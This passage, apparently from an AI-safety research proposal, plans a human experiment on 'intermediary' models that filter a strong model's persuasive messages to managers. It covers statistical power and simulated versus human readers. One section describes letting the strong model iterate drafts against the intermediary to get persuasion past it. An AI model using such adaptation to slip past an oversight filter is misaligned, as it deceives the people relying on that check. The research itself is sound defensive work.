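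Comparing nine filtered versions with the original creates nine chances of a false positive, and a strict correction for that raises the required sample size to about 650 people per group. Adjusting for people's first ratings lowers it, by about half if first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7. If an intermediary removed only 10% of a 13-point effect, detecting the 1.3-point difference would take about 3,700 people per group.

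Measuring an effect precisely also takes more participants than detecting it. With 392 people per group and an observed difference of 4 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. If the original message moved people by exactly 13 points, the intermediary could have removed anywhere from 9% to 52% of that effect. To tell whether a medium intermediary is better than a weak one, researchers would need larger groups or several decisions from each participant.

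#### Letting the strong model adapt

A fair test has to include a strong model that knows about the intermediary. In one version, the strong model would write as if the manager would read its words directly. In the second, the researchers would describe the intermediary to the strong model and let it try several drafts on the intermediary. The difference between the results would show how much protection depends on keeping the intermediary's weaknesses secret. A similar change lowered fact-checkers' accuracy so much that a test without the second version could be badly misleading. To limit the cost, the researchers could run the second version only for the operation that does best in the main experiment.

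### Can models stand in for the people?

Using simulated managers would cost far less than recruiting 8,200 participants, but models and people respond to persuasion differently. In the debate experiments, people corrected many of their mistaken answers, while most of the weaker models showed no comparable gain. A researcher testing only models might have concluded that debate has little value for human judges.

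Models can also react to things that people would probably ignore. Zhao and colleagues found that showing the target a persuader's reasoning raised the rate of successful persuasion from 46% to 66%, while meaningless filler of the same length raised it to 62%. A person who received a page of filler would more likely become suspicious. An intermediary tested on simulated readers could therefore appear to remove much of the persuasion just by shortening messages.

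People and models may also give way at different rates. In the quiz game run by Wilczyński and colleagues, people who had already chosen the right answer switched to the AI's wrong suggestion about 17% of the time, compared with 46% for Zhao's models before they saw any reasoning. The comparison is loose because the questions and persuaders were different and the players knew that some hints were misleading.

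Some models used as judges barely respond to the text. In the 2024 experiment on wrong answers, Ajwani and colleagues report that each judging model gave the same average rating after the explanation whether GPT-4, Claude or GPT-3.5 had written it, while people's ratings differed between the three. One judging model gave an average of exactly 3.00 in several conditions, which suggests that it was choosing the middle of the scale by default. The researchers advise caution about using models to judge what is convincing.

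Simulated readers are still useful for finding obvious faults. If an intermediary drops the failure rate from an honest message, researchers can detect the omission without human participants. They could also use simulations to choose which three intermediaries to include, if they check the simulation against people in at least a few of the groups. A company that relied only on simulated managers might choose an intermediary that cuts every message to 50 words, because longer messages persuade models more, even though its real managers would still believe in the audit.
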